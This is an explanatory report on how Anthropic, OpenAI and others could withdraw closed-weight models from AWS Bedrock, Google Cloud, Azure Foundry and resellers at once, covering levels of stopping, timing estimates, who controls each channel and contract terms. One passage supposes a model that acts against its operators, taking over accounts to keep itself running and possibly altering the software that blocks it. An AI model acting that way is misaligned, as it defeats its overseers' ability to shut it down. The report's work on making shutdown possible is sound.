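# Withdrawing a closed-weight AI model from several cloud platforms at once

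## How one closed model comes to be served by several clouds

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Running the model to answer a request is called inference. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model, even without the help of the company that trained it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but the developers of the most capable models mostly do not. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) sell the answers these models produce without publishing the weights. These are closed-weight models, meaning that only the developer and any partners it has given a copy hold the weights.

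Serving a model means offering inference on it to customers. A developer's first-party service consists of its own apps and programming interface, or API, through which other companies' software sends requests. Developers also sell through hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that rent out computers, storage and software. Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells models through a catalogue called Bedrock. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, sells them through Foundry. Google Cloud sells them through Vertex AI, which Google renamed the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play*.

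Other companies then build on the catalogues. Anthropic's *Claude 3 models on Vertex AI* (2024) gives the example of Quora's chat app Poe, whose users were exchanging millions of messages a day with Claude-based bots. A question typed into such an app can pass through two companies before it reaches the model.

Withdrawing a model from a channel means ceasing to serve it there, whatever the reason and whoever orders it. A developer that sells only through its own service can do this alone. When it also sells through partners, much depends on who runs the inference. In a cloud-operated service, the cloud company runs it on systems it controls. In a developer-operated service, the developer runs it, although the customer buys through the cloud. A reseller only passes requests to a service that someone else runs.

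### Why developers sell through other companies' clouds

In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026), which draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its stock market listing. The share was 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), an article on a Chinese financial news site that relays Reuters' reading of an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus. Sales through the two clouds came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, and Reuters estimates that the clouds kept about $351 million of that, or 16%, as distribution fees.

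The first thing the developer gets for its 16 cents is access to customers who already have an account with the cloud provider. A bank that runs its systems on AWS has already put AWS through its security review and signed a contract, so adding a model from AWS's catalogue is far less trouble than taking on a new supplier. OpenAI hoped to gain such customers when it moved onto Amazon's cloud, as Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* explained at the time. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, told Bloomberg Television that customers had been asking for OpenAI's models for a very long time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026).

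Billing matters because large companies often commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud provider over several years, and they look for purchases that count toward it. Eligible customers who buy Claude through Azure can count the cost against such a commitment and receive one consolidated invoice, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. OpenAI (2026) offered the same for Codex, its coding tool, in its launch post for Amazon's cloud.

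Some customers must also keep their data in a particular country or region. The regional table in Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists the United States under all three clouds, Asia-Pacific under Bedrock and Vertex AI, and Canada under Bedrock alone. A Canadian hospital that must keep its data in Canada can therefore use Claude only through Bedrock, and if Claude is removed from Bedrock, the hospital cannot switch to either of the other clouds.

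Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the hyperscalers own the data centers and chips on which Anthropic's models run. So even the first-party service runs largely on rented machines, and Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic and compete with it in AI. According to 龙, the prospectus lists these overlapping roles as a possible source of conflicts of interest that could hurt Anthropic's access to computing power. A developer that wants a partner to drop a popular model at an hour's notice would be making demands on a company it relies on for computing capacity.

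### From one cloud to three

Anthropic announced Claude's integration with Amazon Bedrock in April 2023, and every AWS customer gained access on 28 September that year (Anthropic, *Claude on Amazon Bedrock now available to every AWS customer*, 2023). Two of the three Claude 3 models became generally available on Google's Vertex AI on 19 March 2024.

Microsoft was the last of the three major clouds to add Claude, on 18 November 2025, in a deal that also brought Anthropic up to $15 billion of investment from Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) noted that this made Claude the only frontier model on all three. According to Anthropic, Microsoft also committed to keeping Claude available in its Copilot products, including GitHub Copilot for programmers and Microsoft 365 Copilot for office work. Tarre's *Claude models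 go live on Microsoft Foundry via Azure* (2026) reported that Claude became generally available on Azure's own hardware at the end of June 2026. Foundry customers can now choose between Claude hosted on Azure and Claude hosted by Anthropic, so one cloud can contain more than one channel.

OpenAI's models took much longer to reach several clouds because of its contract with Microsoft. In July 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, in a deal that also made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The two companies dropped general exclusivity in January 2025 but left the terms for the API in place, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). A business that wanted OpenAI's models inside its own cloud account still had to use Azure for most of them.

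Amazon put pressure on this arrangement in February 2026 by agreeing to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and to build a joint service for AI agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* collects press reports that Microsoft's executives worried the service would breach the exclusivity terms and that the company considered suing. The dispute ended with an amended agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it may now serve all its products on any cloud, while Azure still gets them first in most cases and Microsoft keeps a now non-exclusive licence to the models. In return, OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI's models.

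The next day, OpenAI's models became available on Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) describes this as the first access to OpenAI's frontier models through that service. General availability followed, and Google has since added OpenAI's models to its own catalogue, so Claude is no longer alone in being offered on all three clouds.

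Gemini differs from the other models because its developer, Google, also runs its main cloud. Google therefore needs no outside partner's cooperation to withdraw Gemini from most of its customers. When it announced the OpenAI models, Google Cloud called itself the only hyperscaler with all three leading closed models, which implies that neither Amazon nor Microsoft sells Gemini. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, does. Under an August 2025 deal, it offers Gemini in its own AI service by connecting that service to Vertex AI (Oracle, 2025), and the models keep running on Google's servers, according to TechRadar's *Oracle can now sell Gemini models following major Google Cloud deal*. Oracle is thus a reseller in the sense given above, and its customers would lose Gemini if Google refused the requests Oracle passes on, even if Oracle objected.

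### Four levels of stopping

People speak of "switching off" a model as though there were one switch. At least four different actions go by that name, and each goes further than the last:

1. The operator refuses new requests. This is access revocation: the weights stay where they are, and a rule in front of them turns requests away.
2. The operator also ends the sessions and agents that are already running.
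3. The operator unloads the weights from the machines, so that nobody can run the model there without loading it again.
4. Everyone who holds a stored copy of the weights deletes it, backups included.

Refusing requests to a model is different from ending work already under way. The difference is small for a chatbot, which answers in seconds, but large for an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly, acts on each reply, and may run for hours. In the joint service from Amazon and OpenAI, the agent runs inside the customer's environment while Bedrock handles all the inference, according to The Decoder. If Bedrock refused every call, such an agent would stall at its next step, but if it refused only new sessions, the agent could continue until its task was done. Under either rule, a script the agent had already started on another machine could keep running, because it doesn't need the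 model.

Batch jobs raise a similar problem. A customer submits thousands of requests at once and collects the answers later. Google's platform offers this option for Claude, according to IT Brief Australia. Someone has to decide whether a job accepted before the stop counts as a new request.

What an operator has to do to stop serving a model depends on why it is stopping. If a legal order forbids supplying the model to certain customers, the operator can normally comply by refusing their requests and ending their sessions. It can leave the weights in place because the order covers only supply. But if a government forbids keeping a copy of the weights in some country, the operator has to remove the copies there, even if no customer has used them for months.

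When a model has a dangerous flaw, the operator has to act quickly. Users might discover a phrasing that gets the model to write working attack code, or an agent might start wiping its customers' files. The operator then has to refuse requests and also kill running work, since the harm may be happening in a session that began an hour ago. Unloading the weights adds little protection, and the developer will probably want the same model back within days, with better safeguards.

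The hardest case is a model that acts against its operators, for example by taking over accounts to keep itself running. Revoking access is weak protection here, because the rule that blocks requests is software, and a model with stolen administrator credentials might be able to change it. The operators need to get the weights off every machine, including any the model has reached by itself. It is harder to decide whether to delete the stored copies too. Deletion guards against a restart, but investigators will want at least one copy, kept offline, to find out what went wrong. Deletion is also difficult to confirm from outside, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the developer has to take its partner's word that no backup survives.

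The developer depends more on its partners further along the same scale. It might be able to refuse requests without a partner's help if those requests pass through a system it controls, but only whoever controls the storage can delete what is on it.

### How long a simultaneous stop takes

A simultaneous stop is withdrawal from every channel within a stated, short time. The definition needs a stated time because no one can halt several services in the same instant, and a promise to stop within an hour is very different from a promise to stop within a week. The promise should also name the level of withdrawal, because a channel that no longer accepts new requests may still have agents running.

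For any one channel, call it $i$, the time from the developer's decision to the end of service has four parts:

$$T_i = n_i + d_i + s_i + r_i$$

Here $n_i$ is notice, the time until the request reaches somebody with the power to act on it. The partner's own decision takes $d_i$, which may include a call to its lawyers. The technical change then needs $s_i$ to spread through the partner's systems, and $r_i$ is the time until running work has ended. If some of these steps overlap, the sum overstates the time. The whole stop is complete only when the last channel is:

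$$T = \max_i T_i$$

Clouds run the same model in many regions, so a block has to reach every one of them. Anthropic describes "global endpoints", addresses that send each request to whichever region has spare capacity. If a block has reached only nine of ten regions, such an address may still work, with the tenth region handling the others' requests.

The following example has four channels. All the numbers are invented, and they are in minutes.

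| Channel | Notice | Decision | Spread | Running work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 5 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Cloud A (developer-operated) | 5 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 55 |
| Cloud B (cloud-operated) | 20 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 170 |
| Cloud C (cloud-operated) | 30 | 240 | 45 | 120 | 435 |

The developer stops its own service in 45 minutes, but the full stop takes 435 minutes, a little over seven hours, because Cloud C takes that long. Engineering work on the first two channels would not shorten it. An advance agreement with Cloud C that cut its decision from four hours to fifteen minutes would reduce the total to 210 minutes. If Cloud C could also end running work in half an hour, it would finish in 120 minutes, and Cloud B would become the bottleneck at 170. Without either change, if Cloud C let batch jobs run to completion and the longest took a day, the stop would take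 more than 29 hours.

In the meantime, the slower channels still sell the model. Customers who lose access through one channel can go to another, and some will do so automatically because their software switches to a second supplier whenever the first returns an error. A partial stop can therefore push traffic onto the channels that are slowest to close.

The decision term $d_i$ also depends on whether the developer can force a partner to stop or can only ask. If it can only ask, a willing partner may decide in minutes, but an unwilling one may never agree, in which case neither $d_i$ nor $T$ has an upper limit. If the developer can cut off the channel without the partner, the sum no longer includes the partner's decision time.

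The number of channels therefore matters as well as their speed. Suppose the developer sets a deadline of eight hours and estimates that its own service has a 99% chance of meeting it, Cloud A 97%, Cloud B 90% and Cloud C 80% (invented figures again). If the channels succeed or fail independently, multiplying these chances gives the chance that all of them comply. Adding Cloud A to the developer's own service lowers it from 99% to 96%, adding Cloud B lowers it to 86%, and adding Cloud C lowers it to 69%. A fifth channel with a 90% chance would lower it to 62%.

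Real partners would not act independently. A court order addressed to all of them would tend to make them comply together. Commercial rivalry might do the opposite, since the last cloud still selling a popular model gains the others' customers. However the four channels are linked, the chance that all of them comply is at least 66%, the figure if no two failures ever coincide, and at most 80%, Cloud C's own chance of complying.

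## What service documentation shows about who runs the model

Whether a developer can refuse requests without a partner's help depends on which company controls each step between the customer and the model. Suppose a programmer at a bank sends Claude a question through the bank's cloud account. A login system first checks who is asking. Another system checks whether the account may use this model and is still under its limit on requests per minute. The service then chooses a data center, where a machine with the weights in memory computes the answer, and a log records the exchange.

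A refusal at any one of these steps ends the exchange, so when two companies control different steps, either can shut off the channel without the other. The developer lacks this ability only where the cloud company controls every step. Shutting off a channel this way achieves only access revocation, the mildest of the four levels of stopping.

The companies publish a fair amount about these steps, but mostly to tell privacy and compliance officers which company is the "data processor", the one that handles prompts on the customer's behalf. This documentation isn't meant to explain who can shut a model down. The company that runs the inference can stop it, but it is harder to tell from a privacy page whether any other company can, and for some channels this remains unknown.

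### Bedrock keeps model providers out

AWS is the most explicit of the three clouds about who runs the model. *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS sets up a dedicated "model deployment account" for each provider and runs the models inside AWS. An account here is an isolated section of the cloud with its own permissions. Model providers can't access these accounts, so Anthropic's engineers can't log in to the one where Claude runs on Bedrock, stop a machine there, or delete a file.

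Providers may once have had more control over their models on Bedrock. An answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's help forum, quotes documentation from early 2024 in which each provider had an "escrow account" where it uploaded its models, and Bedrock's own inference account had permission to call them. A provider that can upload a file can often remove it too, but the quoted passage doesn't show whether providers could remove their models. By December 2025 AWS was describing inference as happening only in an account that Bedrock owns and providers can't enter.

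AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes Mantle, the software engine that runs inference on Bedrock. AWS built it to keep out its own staff as well. The machines have no remote login tools, and AWS has to sign and verify every software update before it goes live. The services that handle the weights also produce a cryptographic measurement of the software they run, so AWS can check that nobody has altered it.

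This means that no AWS technician can log in to a machine and shut down the model by hand. AWS has to use its automated controls, which may well be quicker if AWS has built one for this purpose. AWS describes Mantle as a system that checks itself, and the description includes no step at which the engine needs a key or an approval from the model's developer before it answers. A developer that held such a key could stop the service from outside.

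AWS also controls customer access to the machines. Customers identify themselves with AWS credentials or a Bedrock key, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, and AWS sets the quotas. When an account first calls a model sold through AWS's marketplace, Bedrock tries to enable it automatically. Once it is enabled, every user in the account can call it, according to AWS's guide to model access. The Mythos models, Anthropic's most restricted, also require an access grant from AWS, according to Zuplo, whose gateway software connects to Bedrock. Anthropic controls none of these steps, so it can't revoke access on Bedrock by itself.

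AWS's statements about model providers are general, so they cover OpenAI too. According to the *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*, OpenAI supplies only the models and the harness (the program around the model that calls tools and keeps the task going), even in the agent service that the two companies built together.

According to the FAQs, when a customer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on the customer's own data), Bedrock makes a separate copy of the base model and trains that copy, so each fine-tuned version has its own set of weights. An order to stop serving "the model" should state whether it includes these copies, because blocking only the original's name could leave them available.

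### Google and Microsoft publish less

Google Cloud now lists Claude twice in its catalogue, as "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". It describes the Google-managed version as processing data within Google's boundary. For that version, Google sends the invoices, sets the quotas and governs how the service handles data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google can also disable access to the advanced models that Google Cloud puts under a special safety addendum, according to its abuse-monitoring page for the platform.

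Google doesn't appear to have published an equivalent of AWS's statement about closed accounts. Anthropic probably can't log in to Google's inference machines and shut Claude down, since customers choose this route partly to keep their data away from Anthropic. This is a guess, because neither company has described the system publicly, and Anthropic may have some control there that it hasn't disclosed.

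Microsoft also runs the inference for OpenAI's models on Azure, and data stays within Azure's boundary, according to InfoQ (2026), a trade publication for software developers. According to Microsoft's more general documentation, when the company offers a model through a ready-made API, it provides and manages the hosting infrastructure and the address that customers call, and acts as the data processor. To run the models, Microsoft must hold a usable copy of the weights. It isn't public whether OpenAI has any technical means of reaching that copy or stopping it from running.

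InfoQ also quotes an engineer, Gregor Beuster, who expected some German companies to dislike Claude on Azure because Anthropic operates it. He wrote that OpenAI's models are much easier to get approved. Such customers prefer a channel that the developer has no part in running, but on such a channel the developer can't shut the model off itself. A developer that wanted this ability on every channel would have to tell some of its most cautious customers that it, as well as the cloud provider, controls their access to the model.

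### Channels that the developer runs

AWS also sells Claude through the Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic, rather than AWS, operates this service and processes the data outside AWS's boundary, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS checks the customer's identity, keeps the audit log and sends the bill. Two Claude customers with AWS logins and invoices can therefore depend on different companies to keep the model running. If Anthropic wanted to withdraw a model, it could cut off the Claude Platform customer itself but would have to ask AWS to cut off the other.

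New features and models reach this service on the same day as Anthropic's own API, which suggests but doesn't prove that both provide access to the same system. If so, a single block inside Anthropic would cut off access through both. AWS could also cut off access through its service by refusing logins, even if Anthropic wanted to keep serving customers there.

Google's "Anthropic managed" listing has the same basic arrangement. It offers the features of Anthropic's own platform to customers who log in with Google Cloud credentials and pay through Google's marketplace.

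Microsoft's version has changed the most. During the preview, which lasted until the end of June 2026, Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Azure supplied only billing and access, according to the June version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. A reply on Microsoft Q&A, the company's help forum, also described Anthropic as hosting and running the models, with Microsoft providing the platform, deployment and billing.

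Customers could easily misunderstand who runs a model. In *Data Privacy and Security for Partner Models vs Direct from Azure Models*, a question on the same forum, Sankar (2026) asked for help because she understood that Azure ran all the models in the catalogue but had found a page stating that prompts for Claude went to Claude itself.

Even in the preview, Microsoft could refuse requests before they reached Anthropic. Its quota table from May 2026 gave enterprise subscriptions 2,000 requests a minute for the Opus models and 4,000 for some smaller ones. Microsoft set the default for everyone else at zero, so a limit meant for sharing out capacity also blocked their access by default. Anthropic controlled access to Claude Mythos Preview, which only invited customers could use, "solely at Anthropic's discretion".

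Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes two hosting options. Under "hosted on Azure", which came with general availability, Azure's infrastructure receives the request, runs the API and does the computing. Under "hosted on Anthropic", Anthropic's infrastructure does the processing. Anthropic is the operator under both options, so under the first it runs its own model on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft confirms Anthropic's role as operator for the Azure-hosted option, where Anthropic also guarantees the level of service to customers.

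Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* currently lists 18 Claude models. Only seven, from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families, are available hosted on Azure. The other 11, including every Fable and Mythos model, are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so Anthropic can stop them for Foundry customers on its own systems. Fable and Mythos are Anthropic's most capable models and the most likely to need an urgent withdrawal.

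A request to Claude on Azure passes through both Microsoft's and Anthropic's systems. Azure checks the customer's credentials. Each response includes two tracking numbers, one of them from Azure's gateway, so that support staff can trace a fault across both companies. Microsoft can therefore block access to Claude at the credential check or the gateway, and Anthropic can block it at the model.

Blocking access only at login might not cut customers off immediately. Customers can sign in with a temporary token from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. These tokens typically last an hour. If Microsoft stopped issuing them but nothing later in the path refused requests, programs that already had a token might keep working until it expired. Refusing requests at the model would avoid this delay. The refusal must apply to the model itself rather than to a deployment name, because customers can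 name their deployments whatever they like.

Microsoft owns the Azure machines that run seven of the models, but Anthropic operates the service, so Anthropic can presumably unload the weights from those machines. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether Microsoft's staff could copy the weights, or what happens to stored copies when a model leaves the service.

### Resellers and the products behind them

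Smaller resellers depend on an underlying service, as Oracle does with Gemini. Zuplo's gateway translates customers' requests and passes them to Bedrock. When a model on Bedrock doesn't support the type of request, the gateway returns Bedrock's error message to the customer. If AWS withdrew the model, the gateway would presumably return Bedrock's refusal in the same way.

A request can pass through more than one intermediary before it reaches the model. OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers access to many companies' models, is a customer of the Claude Platform on AWS. A request from an OpenRouter user goes through OpenRouter's systems and then AWS's login before Anthropic's service answers it. Any of the three companies could refuse the request.

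A reseller with several suppliers is harder to cut off, and GitHub Copilot seems to be one. A change to its documentation from about March 2026 lists Anthropic itself, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as hosts of the Claude models in Copilot, with data terms for each. GitHub doesn't explain there how it divides requests among them or whether it switches automatically when one fails. If it does switch, Anthropic could refuse GitHub's requests on its own API and on Foundry, and Copilot's users might notice nothing as long as Google Cloud kept serving the models.

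The timing follows from the formula for a simultaneous stop. If a reseller can draw on a set $S$ of sources and doesn't itself cooperate, its customers lose the model only when the last source closes:

$$T_{\text{reseller}} = \max_{i \in S} T_i$$

In the invented example with four channels, a reseller that used only the developer's own service would lose the model after 45 minutes. With Cloud C as a backup, it could keep selling the model for 435 minutes.

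A reseller can also end its own sales at any time, so the developer can ask resellers as well as the host to withdraw the model. This helps when the host is slow, because removing a model from one app may take less time than removing it from a whole cloud. But the developer has to know who the resellers are. On a channel the developer operates, it can see which account sends the requests, though not necessarily the people behind that account. On Bedrock, it may not even see the account.

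When Microsoft's online services use Claude, Anthropic is normally a subprocessor, a company that handles data on Microsoft's behalf. But for models with a data retention requirement, Microsoft treats Anthropic as an independent processor with its own terms, and each customer has to enable those models separately. Two Claude models in the same office software can therefore come under different arrangements, so a shutdown plan that lists Microsoft as a single channel would not be detailed enough.

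### Regional addresses, reserved capacity and queued work

The address a customer calls doesn't reliably show where the model runs. InfoQ notes that a Foundry deployment in Sweden has a European address, but under the "Global Standard" option inference may take place in the United States. Customers who need a guarantee that inference stays in the United States can choose a US data zone. Claude had no European data zone, although OpenAI's models on Azure had one.

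Bedrock has endpoints in each region and can also route a request to another region, within one part of the world or globally. It offers two kinds of endpoint, and both lead to the same Mantle engine. AWS could therefore block a model either in the engine or at both kinds of endpoint, but it doesn't say which it would do.

Offering the model in more regions doesn't give the developer more control. It adds places where the developer has to apply its own block or, if the cloud provider operates the channel, rely on the provider to do so. Regions help only when a government order covers a single country and the service keeps requests inside the region where they arrive. If the service routes requests globally, the operator also has to check where the customer is.

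Reserved capacity changes a cloud company's obligations to a customer more than its technical control of the model. Google Cloud lets customers pay for Claude by use or pay a fixed fee for "provisioned throughput", which is processing capacity held for them. The fee doesn't give customers the weights or any say over the machines, and the cloud company can refuse their requests as easily as anyone else's. But customers who are cut off have reason to complain, because they have paid for capacity they can't use. Google's product page for Fable 5 offers this option and gives a retirement date of "not sooner than June 8, 2027", so some customers will have planned around that date. The operator also has to make sure its block covers both reserved and shared capacity.

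The amount of work still running when the block takes effect also varies by channel. One of Bedrock's two kinds of address accepts background jobs and may briefly queue requests when busy, so AWS has to decide what to do with jobs it has already accepted. Claude on Foundry doesn't support Anthropic's batch service, so a stop there shouldn't have to wait for a day-long batch to finish.

### What the data retention rule adds

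Anthropic has a special data retention rule for what it calls Covered Models, which include the Fable and Mythos models. According to its list of these models, the service must keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every platform where the model is available. Anthropic presents this as a safety measure that helps it catch new kinds of attack. The rule might also have given Anthropic a view of activity on platforms it doesn't run.

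On Bedrock, customer data left AWS only briefly, if at all. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, customers could use it there only if they agreed to let AWS share their data with Anthropic. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* stated that AWS would share prompts and completions, to be retained for up to 30 days. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that this destroyed the reason for buying Claude through Bedrock. It also noticed that the companies' descriptions differed. AWS wrote that the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic wrote that the data stayed in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data where it was stored.

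AWS has since replaced the rule. According to the October version of its *Data retention*, AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days, does any human review itself, and doesn't share customers' content with model providers. It retains all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for later automated checks, and its staff may look at what those checks flag, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026, and AWS plans to let them keep the retained data in their own storage, under their own encryption keys. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic and doesn't pass it on to OpenAI.

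As of July 2026, Google Cloud customers who wanted to use Fable 5 had to share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and they had to turn on this sharing separately for each location where they used the model. Google's logging system can pass such records to the developer, according to Google Cloud's logging guide. On Foundry, Anthropic runs the service and so handles the data directly. Even for the Azure-hosted models, Anthropic reviews content that the safety systems flag, though that content stays on Azure's machines.

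Seeing the traffic helps a developer decide whether to stop a model and for whom. If the developer receives the logs, it can also check afterwards whether requests have stopped. On Bedrock, Anthropic now has to rely on AWS to confirm this, or open an ordinary customer account and try the model. Such a test would catch a failure to block new requests in the regions it covered, but it wouldn't show whether the weights were still on the machines.

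Seeing the traffic doesn't let the developer stop it. Three days after launch, while the data-sharing rule was still in force, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as InfoQ (2026) reported from AWS's notice. Anthropic could have seen from the logs who was using the models on Bedrock, but AWS still had to cut off their access.

To enforce the retention rule, AWS gives every model on Bedrock a list of the retention settings it accepts. If a customer's setting in a region is too strict for Fable 5, Bedrock marks the model as unavailable to that customer there and returns an error to any request. Anthropic decides on exemptions for Claude models. AWS therefore already operates a mechanism that refuses a particular model to particular accounts, on a condition that the developer sets. Anthropic does not operate this mechanism itself, but AWS very probably would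 not need to build anything new to refuse a model to everyone.

### Who can switch off what

The last column of the table lists each company that can make a channel refuse requests on its own. It covers only access revocation. Most entries are inferred from which company runs the model or checks the login, because the companies seldom describe a shutdown directly. "Not published" means that their public documentation appears to leave the point open. Isolated government networks are a separate case and aren't included here.

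| Channel | Who runs the inference | Who holds the weights | Who can switch it off alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | Anthropic | Anthropic, largely on rented machines | Anthropic |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, in accounts closed to Anthropic | AWS |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, in accounts closed to OpenAI | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google; Anthropic's access not published | Google; for Anthropic, not published |
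| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft; OpenAI's access not published | Microsoft; for OpenAI, not published |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, or AWS at the login |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Not published | Anthropic, or Google at the login |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic (includes all Fable and Mythos models) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, or Microsoft at the login |
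| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines; Microsoft's access not published | Anthropic, or Microsoft at the login |
| Reseller with one source | The source's operator | As for the source | The reseller, or anyone who can switch off the source |
| Reseller with several sources, such as GitHub Copilot | Each source's operator | As for each source | The reseller; otherwise every source has to refuse |

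## What the contracts let a developer demand

Anthropic's engineers can't log in to the machines that run Claude on Bedrock, so Anthropic can stop the model there only by getting AWS to do it. Whether AWS has to comply depends on their contract. The main contracts between developers and cloud providers are mostly confidential, so outsiders generally can't check what AWS, Google or Microsoft must do, if anything, when a developer wants a model withdrawn immediately.

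Outsiders can read documents related to a developer's agreement with a cloud company: the terms that the cloud's customers accept, the terms for sellers in its marketplace, the developer's own customer terms, a few joint announcements, and filings with securities regulators. Most of these bind customers rather than cloud companies. They still matter, because a cloud company that must give its customers a year's notice will find it harder to stop offering a model. One of the customer contracts also mentions a right that only an unpublished agreement could create.

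### What has come out so far

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States normally has to file the contracts its business substantially depends on, though it may redact immaterial terms that it treats as confidential. Anthropic's stock market listing could therefore make a cloud agreement public. The figures that journalists have drawn from its prospectus cover sales, distribution fees and computing commitments, not how a model is withdrawn.

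The cloud companies' filings are vaguer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Anthropic's two largest computing deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in the suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals. Google's total is a backlog of cloud orders worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Amazon mentions an "amended commercial arrangement". SpaceX, a smaller supplier, disclosed more in its prospectus, including a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and a right for either side to cancel. But these contracts cover computing that Anthropic buys, so a right to cancel them doesn't include a right to have a model removed from another company's catalogue.

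One central contract, the 36-page agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019, became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The companies signed it before OpenAI sold access to any model and have rewritten their terms several times since, so any recall clause in it would show only what they agreed in 2019.

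### How much notice AWS's customers can expect

AWS (2026) publishes its standard customer agreement, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock. The table combines these with AWS's service terms and its terms for marketplace sellers. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

| Step | Notice or continued service owed | Conditions |
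|---|---|---|
| AWS discontinues a material function of a service | 12 months' notice | Less in an emergency, after a loss of licence rights, or to comply with law |
| AWS ends a marketplace listing | None | None |
| AWS bars a seller from the marketplace | 30 days' notice to the seller, then at least 90 days' service to existing subscribers | AWS may cut subscribers off sooner |
| A seller removes its own product | At least 90 days' support for existing subscribers | "If applicable" |
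| AWS discontinues the Claude Platform on AWS | Prior notice "where practicable" | None |
| Anthropic ends a customer's contract for convenience | 30 days' notice | No waiting period if Anthropic reasonably believes the law forbids the service |
| Anthropic suspends a customer's access | No advance notice, but reasonable efforts to notify | Only on listed grounds |

The twelve-month notice period that seems to rule out a quick withdrawal may not apply to Claude. In its service terms, AWS (2026) puts Bedrock models "sold by third parties" under its marketplace rules, which let it drop a listing "without prior notice". The service terms override the customer agreement where the two conflict. Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* names OpenAI as the seller of that model. AWS can therefore argue that it owes customers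 no notice before withdrawing either model.

Removing a listing stops new sales, but it doesn't necessarily end an existing customer's right to call the model. The same clause lets AWS disable products that customers have already bought if it reasonably determines that the products may violate its policies or the law. A model that is dangerous but legal might not meet that condition, and AWS would then have to rely on the exceptions in the customer agreement.

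The emergency exception covers "an emergency, or risk of harm to the Services or AWS", but doesn't define an emergency. A model that writes working attack code for anyone who asks would very probably qualify. It is less clear that a model would qualify if its developer had lost confidence in it after a worrying test but had no evidence of harm yet.

The exception for "loss of license rights" could help a developer more. If the confidential agreement lets Anthropic revoke AWS's licence to a particular model, doing so would end AWS's right to keep offering it and give AWS a defence against customers who complain about the short notice. If Anthropic can only ask AWS to withdraw the model, AWS has to decide whether the situation counts as an emergency, and its lawyers will want to see evidence.

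AWS may also end a customer's whole agreement immediately if a technology partner leaves or "requires us to change the way we provide the software". AWS is unlikely to drop a bank over one model, but its lawyers evidently expected that some suppliers could impose changes on it.

Customers could recover little money if a model were withdrawn suddenly, whatever notice they are owed. AWS excludes liability for the unavailability of its services and caps its total liability at what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous twelve months. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension and has a similar cap. It also supplies its services "as available" and does not promise that any particular model will stay online.

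AWS charges customers who reserve capacity for the whole term, even if they end their agreement early. The clause on these commitments doesn't mention refunds when AWS withdraws the model. A customer who lost the model mid-term would at least have a specific sum to dispute.

### Delisting leaves existing customers connected

Marketplace rules let a developer remove its own product, but removal mainly affects new customers. AWS (2026) lets sellers remove their products under its terms, and it reserves the right to remove any product itself "at any time and for any reason". According to a 2025 version of an AWS guide for sellers, current buyers keep their access until they cancel and "aren't affected in any way".

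Subscriptions to GPT-5.6 Terra have no end date, so under the ordinary marketplace rules OpenAI could delist the model and existing subscribers could keep using it, possibly for years. Delisting does not even revoke access, because the operator still accepts requests from everyone who subscribed beforehand.

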